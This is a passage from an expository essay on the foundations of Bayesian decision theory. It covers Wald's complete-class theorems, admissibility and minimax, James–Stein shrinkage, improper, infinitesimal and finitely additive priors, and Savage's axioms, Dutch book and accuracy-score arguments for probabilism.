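The proof shows only that the numbers in v are not negative, so some of the prior's probabilities may be zero. Demski at first stated the theorem with a prior that has no zeros, but accepted a correction from a reader called jessicata, who gave a counterexample about forecasting a coin toss in the comments on Demski's post. We announce a probability f that the coin will land heads, and lose (1 − f)² if it does and f² if it doesn't. Always announcing 0 is admissible, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of p does best by announcing p, so 0 is the best forecast only if p is exactly zero.

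Rougier's version, which has finitely many worlds, actions and observations, does guarantee a prior that gives every world a positive probability. Rougier's explanation is that reducing any of an admissible rule's risks, even slightly, would take the rule outside the achievable set. That can't be the whole reason, because it is equally true of the forecast 0.

Whether a change in the forecast is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes in one world relative to the risk it adds in another. Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 reduces the risk by 0.0199 if the coin lands heads and increases it by 0.0001 if it lands tails, a ratio of 199 to 1. Raising it to 0.001 instead gives a ratio of 1,999 to 1. Because the edge of the achievable set is curved, the ratio grows without limit as the increase in the forecast shrinks, so even a tiny probability of heads justifies some small move away from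 0.

With finitely many actions and observations, the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, so the ratio is bounded. A small enough positive probability can then replace a zero. For example, if we could announce only whole percentages, 0 would be the best forecast for anyone who gave heads a probability of up to 0.5%.

### One chooser with several priors

A maximin chooser picks the option with the best worst case, which is called the minimax rule when outcomes are expressed as losses. Wald considered this reasonable when no prior is available, and showed that under general conditions the resulting rule is Bayes-optimal for what he called a least favourable prior. But this prior can change from one problem to the next.

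Suppose the options are (1, 10) and (10, 1). A maximin chooser tosses a fair coin to choose between them, for an expected 5.5 in each world. A Bayesian finds the two options equally good only if both worlds have probability 1/2, so the chooser acts as if that were the prior. Now replace (10, 1) with (4, 1). The chooser takes (1, 10) with probability 1/4 and (4, 1) otherwise, for an expected 3.25 in each world. A Bayesian would be willing to do this only if the first world had probability 3/4. The implied prior on the first world has moved from 1/2 to 3/4, although the worlds are the same and the chooser has learned nothing about them. A Bayesian whose prior stayed at 1/2 would take (1, 10) in the second problem.

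Each of these choices is admissible on its own, but together they are inadmissible if we treat the two problems as one. Suppose the chooser faces both problems in the same unknown world, and the worths add up. Choosing separately gives an expected total of 8.75 in each world. Taking (10, 1) in the first problem and (1, 10) in the second gives 11 in each world, without tossing a coin. A maximin chooser who planned both choices together would choose this pair, and so would act as if a single prior between 1/2 and 3/4 governed both. How much consistency the theorem requires therefore depends on how many choices we treat as one problem.

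No set of probabilities fits the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem. But if both bets depend on the same ball, the preferred pair, "red" and "black or yellow", is certain to pay exactly $100, because the ball is either red or not. The other pair also pays exactly $100. A Bayesian who thinks red and black equally probable could choose either pair, so the choices alone are consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Someone who paid a dollar extra for the preferred pair, however, would get $99 for certain when they could have had $100 for certain.

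Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, makes the general point that people who follow Wald's approach may have preferences that disagree with expected utility, but always choose as if they were maximising it. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to financial markets. A trader who dislikes unknown chances and sees the price before deciding may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. If the trader must instead submit limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will trade, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an expected-utility maximiser.

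The theorem also doesn't require people to act on their actual beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure of urn 2 but says "urn 1" for every colour has an expected loss of 5.94, compared with 0.1 for always saying "urn 2". Always saying "urn 1" is still admissible, because it would be optimal for a different prior.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Demski values the theorem because it concerns the problem the chooser faces. Arguments about exploitation rely on imaginary opponents who offer clever bets, and Demski sees no reason why someone who cares only about results should arrange their decisions to suit a thought experiment. If the chooser's rule is dominated, however, we can help them by pointing out a better one. But a theorem meant as a foundation for probability shouldn't assume probabilities or expected utility at the start, and Wald's version assumes some of both.

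It assumes likelihoods, for example. Demski removes them by making errors of observation part of the world, so that each world determines what is observed. A world where the temperature is zero and the thermometer might read one degree becomes two worlds, one where the thermometer reads zero and one where it reads one. This works, but it weakens the conclusion. With the two urns, we would have six worlds, one for each combination of urn and colour, and all eight rules would be admissible. Even saying "urn 1" only for red would be optimal for some prior, though that prior would not reflect what the urns contain.

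The theorem also needs losses or utilities whose sizes are meaningful. Wald acknowledged that such numbers can be hard to find, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis, and suggested assigning a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and 0 to every correct one. The sizes matter because (2, 2) is worse than the coin toss and (9, 9) is not, although 2 and 9 both lie between 1 and 10. The prior also depends on the sizes. If we double the utilities in the first world, (1, 10) and (10, 1) become (2, 10) and (20, 1), and the chooser who tosses a fair coin between them now seems to give the first world a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The chooser's behaviour hasn't changed, so we can't infer a probability from it unless we know how to compare utilities between worlds.

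The proof doesn't require the weights to be probabilities. Demski points out that we can replace the worlds with people, and the worth of an option in each world with its worth to each person. The same proof then shows that if a choice can't be made better for anyone without making it worse for someone else, it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each weight is how much a person counts, not a degree of belief. In the comments on Demski's post, jessicata objected that such a sum only rationalises a choice after the fact, since the group might have reached it by a different bargaining procedure, and that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed.

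Demski's most ambitious step is to remove the assumption that the chooser values a coin toss by its expected worth. He makes the coin part of the world, so that each world splits into one where it lands heads and one where it lands tails. This gives us independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, under which a toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C whenever A is better than B. After the split, "A if heads, C if tails" is better than "B if heads, C if tails" in the heads worlds and equally good in the tails worlds, so it dominates.

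But the same move undoes the argument against (2, 2). The coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) is now worth 1 in two of the four worlds and 10 in the other two, while (2, 2) is worth 2 in all four, so the toss no longer dominates. Averaging over heads and tails therefore needs another justification. Demski's sketch uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences, which are roughly those where what happens in one world doesn't affect how we rank outcomes in another. Separability is an axiom about preferences, like Savage's, and someone can reject it without choosing a dominated option. Furtado (2022) starts openly from such axioms in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, on the grounds that Wald's theory had never had a formal foundation in choice.

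The theorem assumes a fixed list of worlds. If we add a third world in which (2, 2) is worth 100 and the other options are worth nothing, (2, 2) becomes admissible and is optimal under some prior.

### Manski's farmer

In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, the economist Charles Manski (2008) accepts dominance but denies that it leads to expected utility. He argues that advice should concern only the choice a person actually faces, which rules out axioms about consistency between hypothetical choices. In his view, when we know nothing about how likely the worlds are, the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid dominated actions. When we do know some probabilities, he adds only that we should avoid an action if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some level. Maximising expected utility satisfies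 both conditions, but so do other methods, such as maximising the median result.

Manski's main example is a farmer with three fields. The farmer must choose between corn and soy in the first field, soy and fallow in the second, and corn and fallow in the third. If the season favours corn, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1. If it favours soy, these figures are reversed. Fallow land earns nothing. A maximin farmer who doesn't randomise could plant corn in the first field and soy in the second and leave the third fallow, for a profit of 1 in either season. These choices form a cycle, with corn chosen over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn. Manski considers them rational because no other planting plan dominates them and they spread the risk.

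According to Demski, Manski's later paper, *Actualist rationality* (2011), dismisses the complete-class theorem as another bad argument for expected utility. Demski replies that the theorem meets Manski's demands almost exactly, because it uses only dominance within the problem at hand.

They give different results for the farmer's fields. Planting corn, soy and corn earns 3 in a corn season and 0 in a soy season, while planting soy, soy and corn earns 0 in a corn season and 3 in a soy season. Tossing a coin to choose between these two plans gives an expected profit of 1.5 in either season, compared with 1 for the plan that Manski defends. If profits are utilities, the coin toss dominates Manski's plan, and no prior makes his plan optimal. His plan is still acceptable by his standard, because the coin toss has an even chance of earning nothing.

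A Bayesian can defend the cautious plan as well, by denying that profits are utilities. Suppose a season without profit would nearly ruin the farmer, so that profits of 0, 1 and 3 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.75 in either season, while the cautious plan has a utility of 1, which makes it optimal for a farmer who thinks the two seasons equally likely. We would have to know a farmer's utilities before we could predict from the theorem that the farmer will not plant this way.

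## Complete-class theorems with infinitely many possible worlds

With finitely many worlds, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. But many problems have infinitely many. Suppose we want to know how many seconds fast or slow a clock is. The true value θ could be any real number, and each number is a different world. We get one reading x, whose error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Our loss is the squared difference between our estimate and θ.

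The obvious estimate is x itself. Its risk is the variance of the error, 1 in every world. With several readings, the estimate would be their average, the sample mean, and everything below would still apply.

### An admissible rule that is optimal for no prior

A Bayesian would move the estimate towards values that seemed likely beforehand. Duanmu and Roy (2021) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that if the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance k², the best estimate is k²/(k² + 1) times x, and its average risk is also k²/(k² + 1). With k = 10, the Bayesian multiplies x by about 0.99 and has an average risk of about 0.99. Using x itself has a risk of 1, so x is not optimal for this prior.

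No other prior makes x optimal either. Under squared error, the best estimate is the mean of the posterior. Write m(x) for the probability density of the reading x, averaged over the prior. Differentiating a normal density with respect to x multiplies it by θ − x, so

m′(x) = m(x) × (posterior mean − x).

The posterior mean can equal x for every reading only if m′ is zero everywhere, which would make all readings equally likely. But a constant density over an infinite line integrates to zero or infinity, not 1.

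Even so, x is admissible. Suppose some rule dominated it, and had a risk at least 0.01 lower whenever θ was between −1/2 and 1/2. Under a normal prior with k = 1,000, θ falls in that range with probability 0.0004, so the rule's average risk would be at least 0.000004 below 1. But no rule can have an average risk more than 0.000001 below 1 under this prior, so no such rule exists. The same argument, known as Blyth's method, works for any improvement over any interval, because as k grows, the interval's probability falls in proportion to 1/k, while the most that any rule can gain falls in proportion to 1/k².

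### Stein's result for three or more quantities

Now suppose we read p unrelated clocks once each, and our loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting the readings has a risk of p. The most that any rule can gain under the normal prior still falls in proportion to 1/k², but the probability of a small region of worlds now falls in proportion to 1/kᵖ. With two clocks these rates are equal, so the argument above no longer works. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, used a different argument to prove that reporting the readings is still admissible in this case. With three or more clocks, he proved that another rule dominates reporting the readings.

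James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for such a rule. We multiply every reading by

1 − (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + xₚ²).

If ten squared readings add up to 20, the factor is 0.6, so a reading of 3 becomes an estimate of 1.8. The risk is p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)], where E stands for the expected value and K is a random whole number with a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. If all ten clocks are exactly right, K is always 0 and the risk is 2 instead of 10:

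| True error of each of the ten clocks | Risk of reporting the readings | Risk of the James–Stein rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 2 |
| 1 second | 10 | 6.2 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 9.94 |

Stein explained why the reading on one clock should affect our estimate for another, which seems absurd. Taken together, the readings tend to be too far from zero. Each squared reading exceeds the squared true value by 1 on average, so the sum of the squares is too large by about p. With many clocks this excess is predictable, and we can correct for it by shrinking the readings towards zero. We could also shrink them towards any other point chosen in advance. Stein thanked two colleagues who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

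The improvement is only in the total error, and the error for a single clock can increase. Suppose one of a hundred clocks is 10 seconds fast and the others are right. The James–Stein factor is then about 1/2. By Stein's approximation, the squared errors for the 99 correct clocks add up to about 25 instead of 99, but the squared error for the fast clock rises from about 1 to about 25. Someone who cared mainly about that clock would prefer the plain readings. James and Stein also found a similar improvement for loss functions that grow more slowly than squared error for large errors, and for errors that are not normally distributed.

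The James–Stein rule resembles the Bayesian one. Under a normal prior with variance k², the average value of (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + xₚ²) is 1/(k² + 1), so the rule estimates the Bayesian's factor from the data and does not require k. But it too is inadmissible. For example, when the squared readings add up to less than p − 2, the factor multiplying the readings is negative, so each estimate has the opposite sign from its reading.

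### Limits of Bayes-optimal rules and improper priors

Reporting the reading of a single clock is not Bayes-optimal, but it is the limit of the Bayesian rules as k grows. To restore the link with Bayes, statisticians therefore looked for weaker conditions that every admissible rule would satisfy. Duanmu and Roy survey these results, which all restrict the problem in some way:

| What every admissible rule is | Main conditions on the problem |
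|---|---|
| Optimal for an ordinary prior | The set of worlds is compact (for real numbers, a bounded range that includes its endpoints, for example), and every rule's risk varies continuously from world to world |
| Within any chosen distance of optimal, for a prior that can depend on the distance | The set of rules is compact, and a limit of rules never has a higher risk than the limit of their risks |
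| A limit of Bayes-optimal rules | Every observation is possible in every world, and the loss is strictly convex in the estimate and grows without bound as the estimate does |
| Optimal for an improper prior | The data follow an exponential family (a group of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson), and the loss is continuous, strictly convex and unbounded |

In the first row, we know the clock is at most an hour wrong. Reporting x is then inadmissible, because we could improve on it by reporting 3,600 whenever the reading is above 3,600 seconds.

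One of Duanmu and Roy's examples shows why the first row requires continuity. A coin's chance of heads can be any number above 0, up to 1. We toss it once and estimate the chance, with squared error as the loss. To make the set of worlds compact, Duanmu and Roy fill the gap at 0 with a world where the coin always lands heads, so the risk jumps there. Always answering 0 is admissible. A rule that gives a positive answer after tails does worse than always answering 0 when the true chance is close enough to 0, and a rule that answers 0 after tails and some positive number b after heads does worse when the true chance is below b/2. But no prior makes 0 the best answer, because the best answer is the posterior mean, and the posterior mean of a positive number is positive.

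An improper prior assigns weights to worlds as a prior does, but the weights have an infinite total. For the clock, we can give equal weight to all intervals of equal length. After one reading, x, Bayes' theorem then gives a proper posterior, a normal distribution centred on x, and the best estimate is x.

The weights we started with are not degrees of belief, though. They make a two-second interval twice as plausible as a one-second interval, but they do not determine how confident to be that the clock is within an hour of the correct time. Dividing by the infinite total would give that proposition a probability of zero, even if we replaced the hour with a century or any other finite limit. We therefore cannot use the weights to decide which bets to accept before the reading.

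Improper priors can also lead to dominated rules. With ten clocks, equal weights lead us to the rule of reporting the readings, which the James–Stein rule dominates. In another of Duanmu and Roy's examples, we estimate the spread of a normal distribution from n measurements. Under one standard improper prior, we divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, and under another we divide it by n. With the loss function they use, dividing by n has a higher risk than dividing by n − 1, by the same amount in every world (about 0.19 when n is 2). No ordinary prior could lead to a rule with this defect, because a rule that is worse by a fixed amount in every world is also worse on average.

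### Priors with infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy's main theorem avoids the restrictions in the table. They call a rule extended admissible if no alternative beats it by at least some fixed positive amount in every world. The James–Stein rule dominates simply reporting the readings of ten clocks, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the true values grow, so reporting the readings is still extended admissible.

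The theorem uses nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimal and infinite numbers to the real numbers and keeps the usual rules of arithmetic. A rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior in this larger number system, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. For a single clock, under a normal prior with an infinite standard deviation k, reporting x has an average risk of 1, and the lowest possible is 1 − 1/(k² + 1), which is infinitesimally less. The general proof puts all the worlds into a set that is infinite but behaves like a finite one in this number system, then separates two convex sets with a hyperplane, as in the finite proof.

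*Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) shows that a rule is admissible in the ordinary sense if and only if there is a prior that gives every world a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability and under which no ordinary rule has a lower average risk. For the clock, *Nonstandard analysis and statistical decision theory* (Schrittesser, 2022) notes that reporting x has the lowest average risk of any ordinary rule under the normal prior with an infinite k. The Bayesian rule has a slightly lower average risk, but it is not an ordinary rule because it multiplies x by a number infinitesimally below 1.

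Duanmu and colleagues reject the idea that this is a "weakened notion of prior", because the priors obey the usual rules within the larger number system. They are right mathematically, but such a prior would be a very strange set of beliefs. Someone who held the prior with an infinite k would be almost certain that the clock was wrong by more than any period they could name, even a century. They would give any bounded range of errors a probability above zero, but too small to justify betting a cent to win any ordinary prize.

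### Finitely additive priors

The third probability axiom, as stated earlier, lets us add the probabilities of finitely many propositions that exclude each other. Standard probability theory also requires this for infinite sequences of propositions. Without that requirement, we can have a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 although one of them is certain to win.

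*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) proves that if priors and randomisation can be finitely additive, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal and every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. The only other condition is that losses have a lower bound. In the coin example, a finitely additive prior can assign probability 1 to the chance of heads being above 0, and also probability 1 to its being below 1/10, below 1/100 and below each other positive number. Always answering 0 then has an average loss of 0, so it is optimal. The paper also shows that if a rule with bounded risk is not optimal for any finitely additive prior, some alternative is better by at least a fixed amount in every world.

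These priors obey the axioms but lack several features that make a prior useful. For example, nobody can write down a prior like the one for the coin. Its existence follows from a theorem about mathematical objects called ultrafilters, and that theorem does not show how to construct one.

There may also be no optimal rule. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the true value is a number between 0 and 1, and we name an interval. Our loss is 1 divided by the interval's length if it contains the true value, plus 0.1 times the length we left out. Suppose that, for each positive number, we are certain that the true value is below it. Naming the interval from 1/n to 1 then gives an average loss of 0.1/n, so a larger n is always better, but no interval brings the average loss down to zero.

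Finally, averages can depend on the order in which we calculate them. Suppose we draw a winner from each of two fair lotteries over the whole numbers. Whatever the first winner is, the second is certain to be larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are less than or equal to the first. By the same reasoning, whatever the second winner is, the first is certain to be larger. Schervish and colleagues therefore fix the order, averaging over the data before averaging over the prior, and do not calculate any posteriors. Their theorem identifies which policies are optimal in advance, but not what to believe after an observation.

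### A machine with finitely many inputs and outputs

These difficulties do not undermine step 1 of the argument for Bayesianism for a machine with finitely many possible inputs and outputs, even if it could face infinitely many possible worlds. Such a machine has only finitely many deterministic policies, and all its randomised policies are mixtures of these. For example, a machine whose input is the result of one coin toss and whose output is a whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101² = 10,201 deterministic policies, however many worlds there are.

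Duanmu and colleagues prove a lemma that reduces such a problem to finitely many worlds. If a policy is admissible, any alternative with different risks does worse than it in at least one world, and so do all policies sufficiently similar to that alternative. Because the alternatives are mixtures of finitely many policies, finitely many such groups of similar policies cover them, and we need only one world for each group. (Schrittesser handles alternatives very close to the original policy separately. Each lies between the original and a more distant policy, so it does worse than the original in the same world as the more distant one.) The finite theorem then gives us an ordinary prior that assigns positive probability to each of the chosen worlds and zero to the rest. So step 1 holds for this machine without infinitesimals or improper priors.

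The coin example shows why the outputs have to be finite as well as the inputs. There are only two possible observations, but the answer can be any number from 0 to 1, and no ordinary prior makes it optimal to always answer 0. If we restrict the answers to whole percentages, as in the previous section, 0 is optimal for someone certain that the chance of heads is below 0.5%. If answers can be given to a hundredth of a percentage point, the prior has to be concentrated below 0.005%. The machine always gives the same answer, but the prior has to be closer to zero as the available answers become more precise. The prior therefore depends partly on which answers are available, so we can't treat it as a measure of what the machine believes about the coin.

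A policy for a machine that acts repeatedly has to cover every possible history of inputs. A machine that receives 1,000 bits and then gives a one-bit answer has 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Because this number is finite, an ordinary prior exists for every admissible policy, though no one could find it by checking the alternatives one by one. A machine with no fixed limit on how long it runs has infinitely many policies, and we can guarantee an ordinary prior only under further conditions, such as those in the first row of the table.

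## Arguments from preferences, bets and accuracy scores

Wald's theorems can yield a prior only after we supply numerical losses whose sizes are meaningful. Savage's theorem starts from a person's preferences alone and derives both their utilities and their probabilities. Two other arguments concern belief more directly. One holds that incoherent beliefs lead to bets with a guaranteed loss. The other holds that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some other set of beliefs is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is.

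### Savage's axioms

In Savage's framework, an act has an outcome in every possible state of the world, and a person ranks all the acts. The main axioms are:

- **Ordering.** The person can compare any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- **Sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome doesn't affect which act the person prefers.
- **Stable outcomes.** The person ranks outcomes the same way in every state.
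- **Stable bets.** If the person would rather win a prize on A than on B, they would also rather win any other prize on A than on B.
- **Fine division.** If the person prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing an outcome in just one of them never reverses the preference.

The last two axioms are about belief. Because stable bets makes the choice of prize irrelevant, we can define "A is more probable than B" as "the person would rather bet on A than on B". The sure-thing principle then makes this ranking behave like probability. Suppose someone would rather bet on A than on B, and C can't happen together with either. Both bets lose if C happens. If we change both bets so that they win when C happens, the preference stays the same, so "A or C" is more probable than "B or C".

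Comparing events with finely divided sets of equally probable results turns the ranking into numbers. Suppose someone would rather bet on rain than on five of the eight possible results of three coin tosses, but would rather bet on six of them than on rain. If they consider the eight results equally probable, their probability of rain lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Ten tosses would narrow this range to a width of about 0.001. The resulting probabilities are finitely additive. Extending this to infinite sequences requires a further continuity assumption, as Howson notes in *Beyond Finite Additivity*.

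The best-known objection is Ellsberg's urn. Bets on "red" and "black" both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, while bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100 if it is. The two pairs of bets are otherwise identical, so the sure-thing principle does not allow someone to prefer "red" in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Savage treated such preferences as mistakes when he replied to a similar puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Savage had at first broken the principle in that puzzle, but changed his choice after thinking it over. However, Ellsberg reported that Savage also wanted to break the principle in Ellsberg's own examples. If people still have these preferences after reflection, the theorem gives them no reason to change, because it assumes the principle they reject.

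Preferences can also misrepresent beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a recession has a probability of 1/3 and values money twice as much in a recession as otherwise. They are indifferent between winning $100 if there is a recession and winning $100 if there isn't. Their preferences can satisfy all the axioms, but Savage's method gives the recession a probability of 1/2, because it assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state.

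### Bets with a guaranteed loss

De Finetti, and Frank Ramsey before him, used a much smaller set of choices. Take tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true, and ask someone for prices at which they would either buy or sell. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and the prices are $0.30 for A, $0.30 for B and $0.70 for "A or B". A bookmaker can then make three trades with this person, whose gains and losses are:

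| Trade | If A | If B | If neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A or B" for $0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Sells A for $0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Sells B for $0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book. If the price of "A or B" were $0.50, the bookmaker could reverse the trades and again take $0.10, so only $0.60 is safe. Similar trades guarantee a loss for anyone who sets a negative price, or a price other than $1 for a ticket that is certain to pay. If the prices are coherent, we can use them as probabilities, and the average profit on every trade is then zero, so no combination of trades can lose money in every case.

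But people can refuse to post such prices. Someone might buy A for up to $0.20 and sell it for $0.40 or more, do the same for B, and buy "A or B" for up to $0.60 and sell it for $0.80 or more. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this person, whose prices fit a set of probability functions rather than a single one. The argument therefore arrives at a single probability by requiring people to buy and sell at the same price.

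The other common objection is that a belief is different from a willingness to bet. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. If Joachim buys a £100 bet that she is both for £50 and sells a £100 bet that she is an astrophysicist for £40, he loses at least £10. But a degree of belief also affects what we feel, plan and hope, so Joachim could have these beliefs without being willing to make both trades.

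Claiming only that beliefs make bets likely doesn't help much. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone gives a credence of 1/1,001 to each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. To lose money for certain, they have to sell a ticket on every proposition. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of producing the matching sale, they make all 1,000 sales about once in 23,000 attempts.

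### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Defenders of the argument often reply that the loss only illustrates a problem that exists even without a bookmaker. A ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and B pay together, so a person who values the first ticket at $0.70 and the pair at $0.60 has given the same payoff two different values.

This is a good reply if two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Someone who dislikes unknown chances can deny that. They might pay $0.20 for a ticket on black in Ellsberg's urn, $0.20 for one on yellow, and $0.67 for one on "black or yellow". In their view, the second ticket is worth more to someone who already has the first, because the unknown proportion of black to yellow no longer matters. They would not sell both separate tickets for $0.20 each while holding neither, so they also avoid the loss.

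Brian Hedden raises another problem for the Dutch book argument, which Pettigrew discusses in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. Cináed is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. If his fair price for a £100 bet on rain is £60, he should be glad to sell one for £65. But if he weighs each outcome of the sale by his credence in it, he gets 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, so he should refuse. Hedden shows that some people with incoherent credences who calculate this way are safe from Dutch books.

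Pettigrew replies that they will still choose dominated options. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities is true. Someone has credence 0.7 in the first and 0 in "second or third", but also 0.8 in "first or second" and 0 in the third. One option is worth 78 in the first case and 77 otherwise, so they value it at 0.7 × 78 = 54.6. Another is worth 75 in the third case and 74 otherwise, so they value it at 0.8 × 74 = 59.2. They choose the second option, though it is worse in every case. Pettigrew proves that credences can lead to such choices unless they are a probability function multiplied by some constant up to 1. The argument needs no bookmaker, but it assumes that people maximise expected utility.

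### Accuracy scores

Someone who is 60% confident in A and 60% confident in not-A seems to have gone wrong even if they never bet or choose anything. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, gives one way to explain why. We count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between each degree of belief and that value, and add up the squares. Lower scores are better. Whether A is true or false, one belief is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Believing each to degree 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, so the original beliefs are dominated, meaning that an alternative scores better whether or not A is true.

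Joachim's beliefs are dominated too, by giving 0.45 to both of his propositions:

| Sarah is | Joachim's score | Score with 0.45 for both |
|---|---|---|
| An astrophysicist and an activist | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| An astrophysicist only | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| Not an astrophysicist | 0.45 | 0.405 |

To see where 0.45 comes from, we can plot Joachim's beliefs as the point (0.6, 0.3) and the three cases as the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Coherent beliefs are averages of these three points, weighted by the probabilities of the cases, so they fill the triangle between them. The nearest point in the triangle to (0.6, 0.3) is (0.45, 0.45). If we draw a line through (0.45, 0.45) at right angles to the segment joining the two points, the whole triangle is on the far side of the line from (0.6, 0.3). Moving from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.45, 0.45) therefore brings Joachim's beliefs closer to every corner of the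 triangle. The Brier score is the squared distance to the corner for the true case, so the move lowers his score in all three cases. De Finetti used this geometry to prove the result for any finite list of propositions.

Coherent beliefs are never dominated. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.6, who expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 0.65 instead would raise the expected score to 0.2425, which is worse. A score is strictly proper if, as here, announcing your actual probability always gives a better expected score than announcing any other number. Under such a score, a coherent person expects any rival set of beliefs to score worse than their own, which would be impossible if the rival did at least as well in every case.

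Predd and colleagues prove both halves of the result for every continuous, strictly proper score that we add up over propositions. In place of squared distance, they use the Bregman divergence. This takes a convex curve φ and measures how far it rises above its tangent at x by the time it reaches y:

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

With φ(x) = x², this is (y − x)², and the nearest-point argument works for the other curves too. For instance, the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A give a total score of 1.43 whichever is true, and credences of 0.5 in both give 1.39. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other strictly proper scores yield the same concept of coherence as de Finetti's bets.

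### Why the score should be strictly proper

We could also measure inaccuracy by plain distance, without squaring. The philosopher Patrick Maher defended this, partly because people do something similar when they average exam marks. But Joyce points out in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, by this measure, being certain that a fair die won't land on any of its faces is more accurate than giving each face 1/6. Whichever face comes up, giving each face 1/6 has a total error of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, while giving each face 0 has a total error of 1.

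Joyce argues for strictly proper scores on the grounds that any probabilities might be the right ones to have, for example because they match the known objective chances. If a score led someone with those probabilities to expect other beliefs to be more accurate, that person would have a reason to abandon the right probabilities.

Ajalloeian argues that an argument that requires strictly proper scores begs the question, because the requirement guarantees from the start that anyone with coherent credences will expect them to score best, but gives no such guarantee for incoherent credences. In a separate paper, Pruss considers someone who already has a method for making decisions with incoherent credences. This person could ask for a score under which they would also expect their own credences to do best, but no such score meets the other conditions of the theorems. Pruss concludes that accuracy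 arguments give "some evidence for probabilism, but not very much".

These scores also have a practical justification. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a proof of Mark Schervish's theorem that, under some restrictions, every strictly proper score can be written as an integral. We can read the integral as a series of bets. Suppose someone with credence x can buy a $1 ticket on A at every price t from 0 to 1, and buys whenever t is below x. If A is false, they lose t on each ticket they bought, which adds up to x²/2. If A is true, they miss a profit of 1 − t on each ticket they didn't buy, which adds up to (1 − x)²/2. This is half the Brier score. Other strictly proper scores give more weight to some prices than to others. So a strictly proper score makes sense for anyone who will use a credence in decisions they can't yet foresee. But this reason for using the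 scores brings back the link between beliefs and bets that the accuracy argument was supposed to avoid.

### Lindley's theorem

In 1982, the statistician Dennis Lindley proved a result that does not require the score to be strictly proper. Let f₁(x) be the score for giving the number x to a true proposition and f₀(x) the score for giving it to a false one. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) lists Lindley's assumptions. We add the scores over propositions and reject dominated numbers. One number is acceptable for certain truth, and a lower one for certain falsehood. The derivatives f₁′ and f₀′ must also be continuous, and each can be zero at no more than one point.

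Someone with a probability of p expects a score of p × f₁(x) + (1 − p) × f₀(x). At the best x, the derivative is zero, so p × f₁′(x) + (1 − p) × f₀′(x) = 0, which gives

p = f₀′(x) / (f₀′(x) − f₁′(x)).

Lindley proved that if someone's numbers are undominated, this formula turns them into probabilities. For the Brier score, f₀(x) = x² and f₁(x) = (1 − x)², so f₀′(x) = 2x and f₁′(x) = −2(1 − x). The formula gives p = 2x/(2x + 2 − 2x) = x, so undominated numbers must already be probabilities. The same is true of the other strictly proper scores that meet Lindley's conditions.

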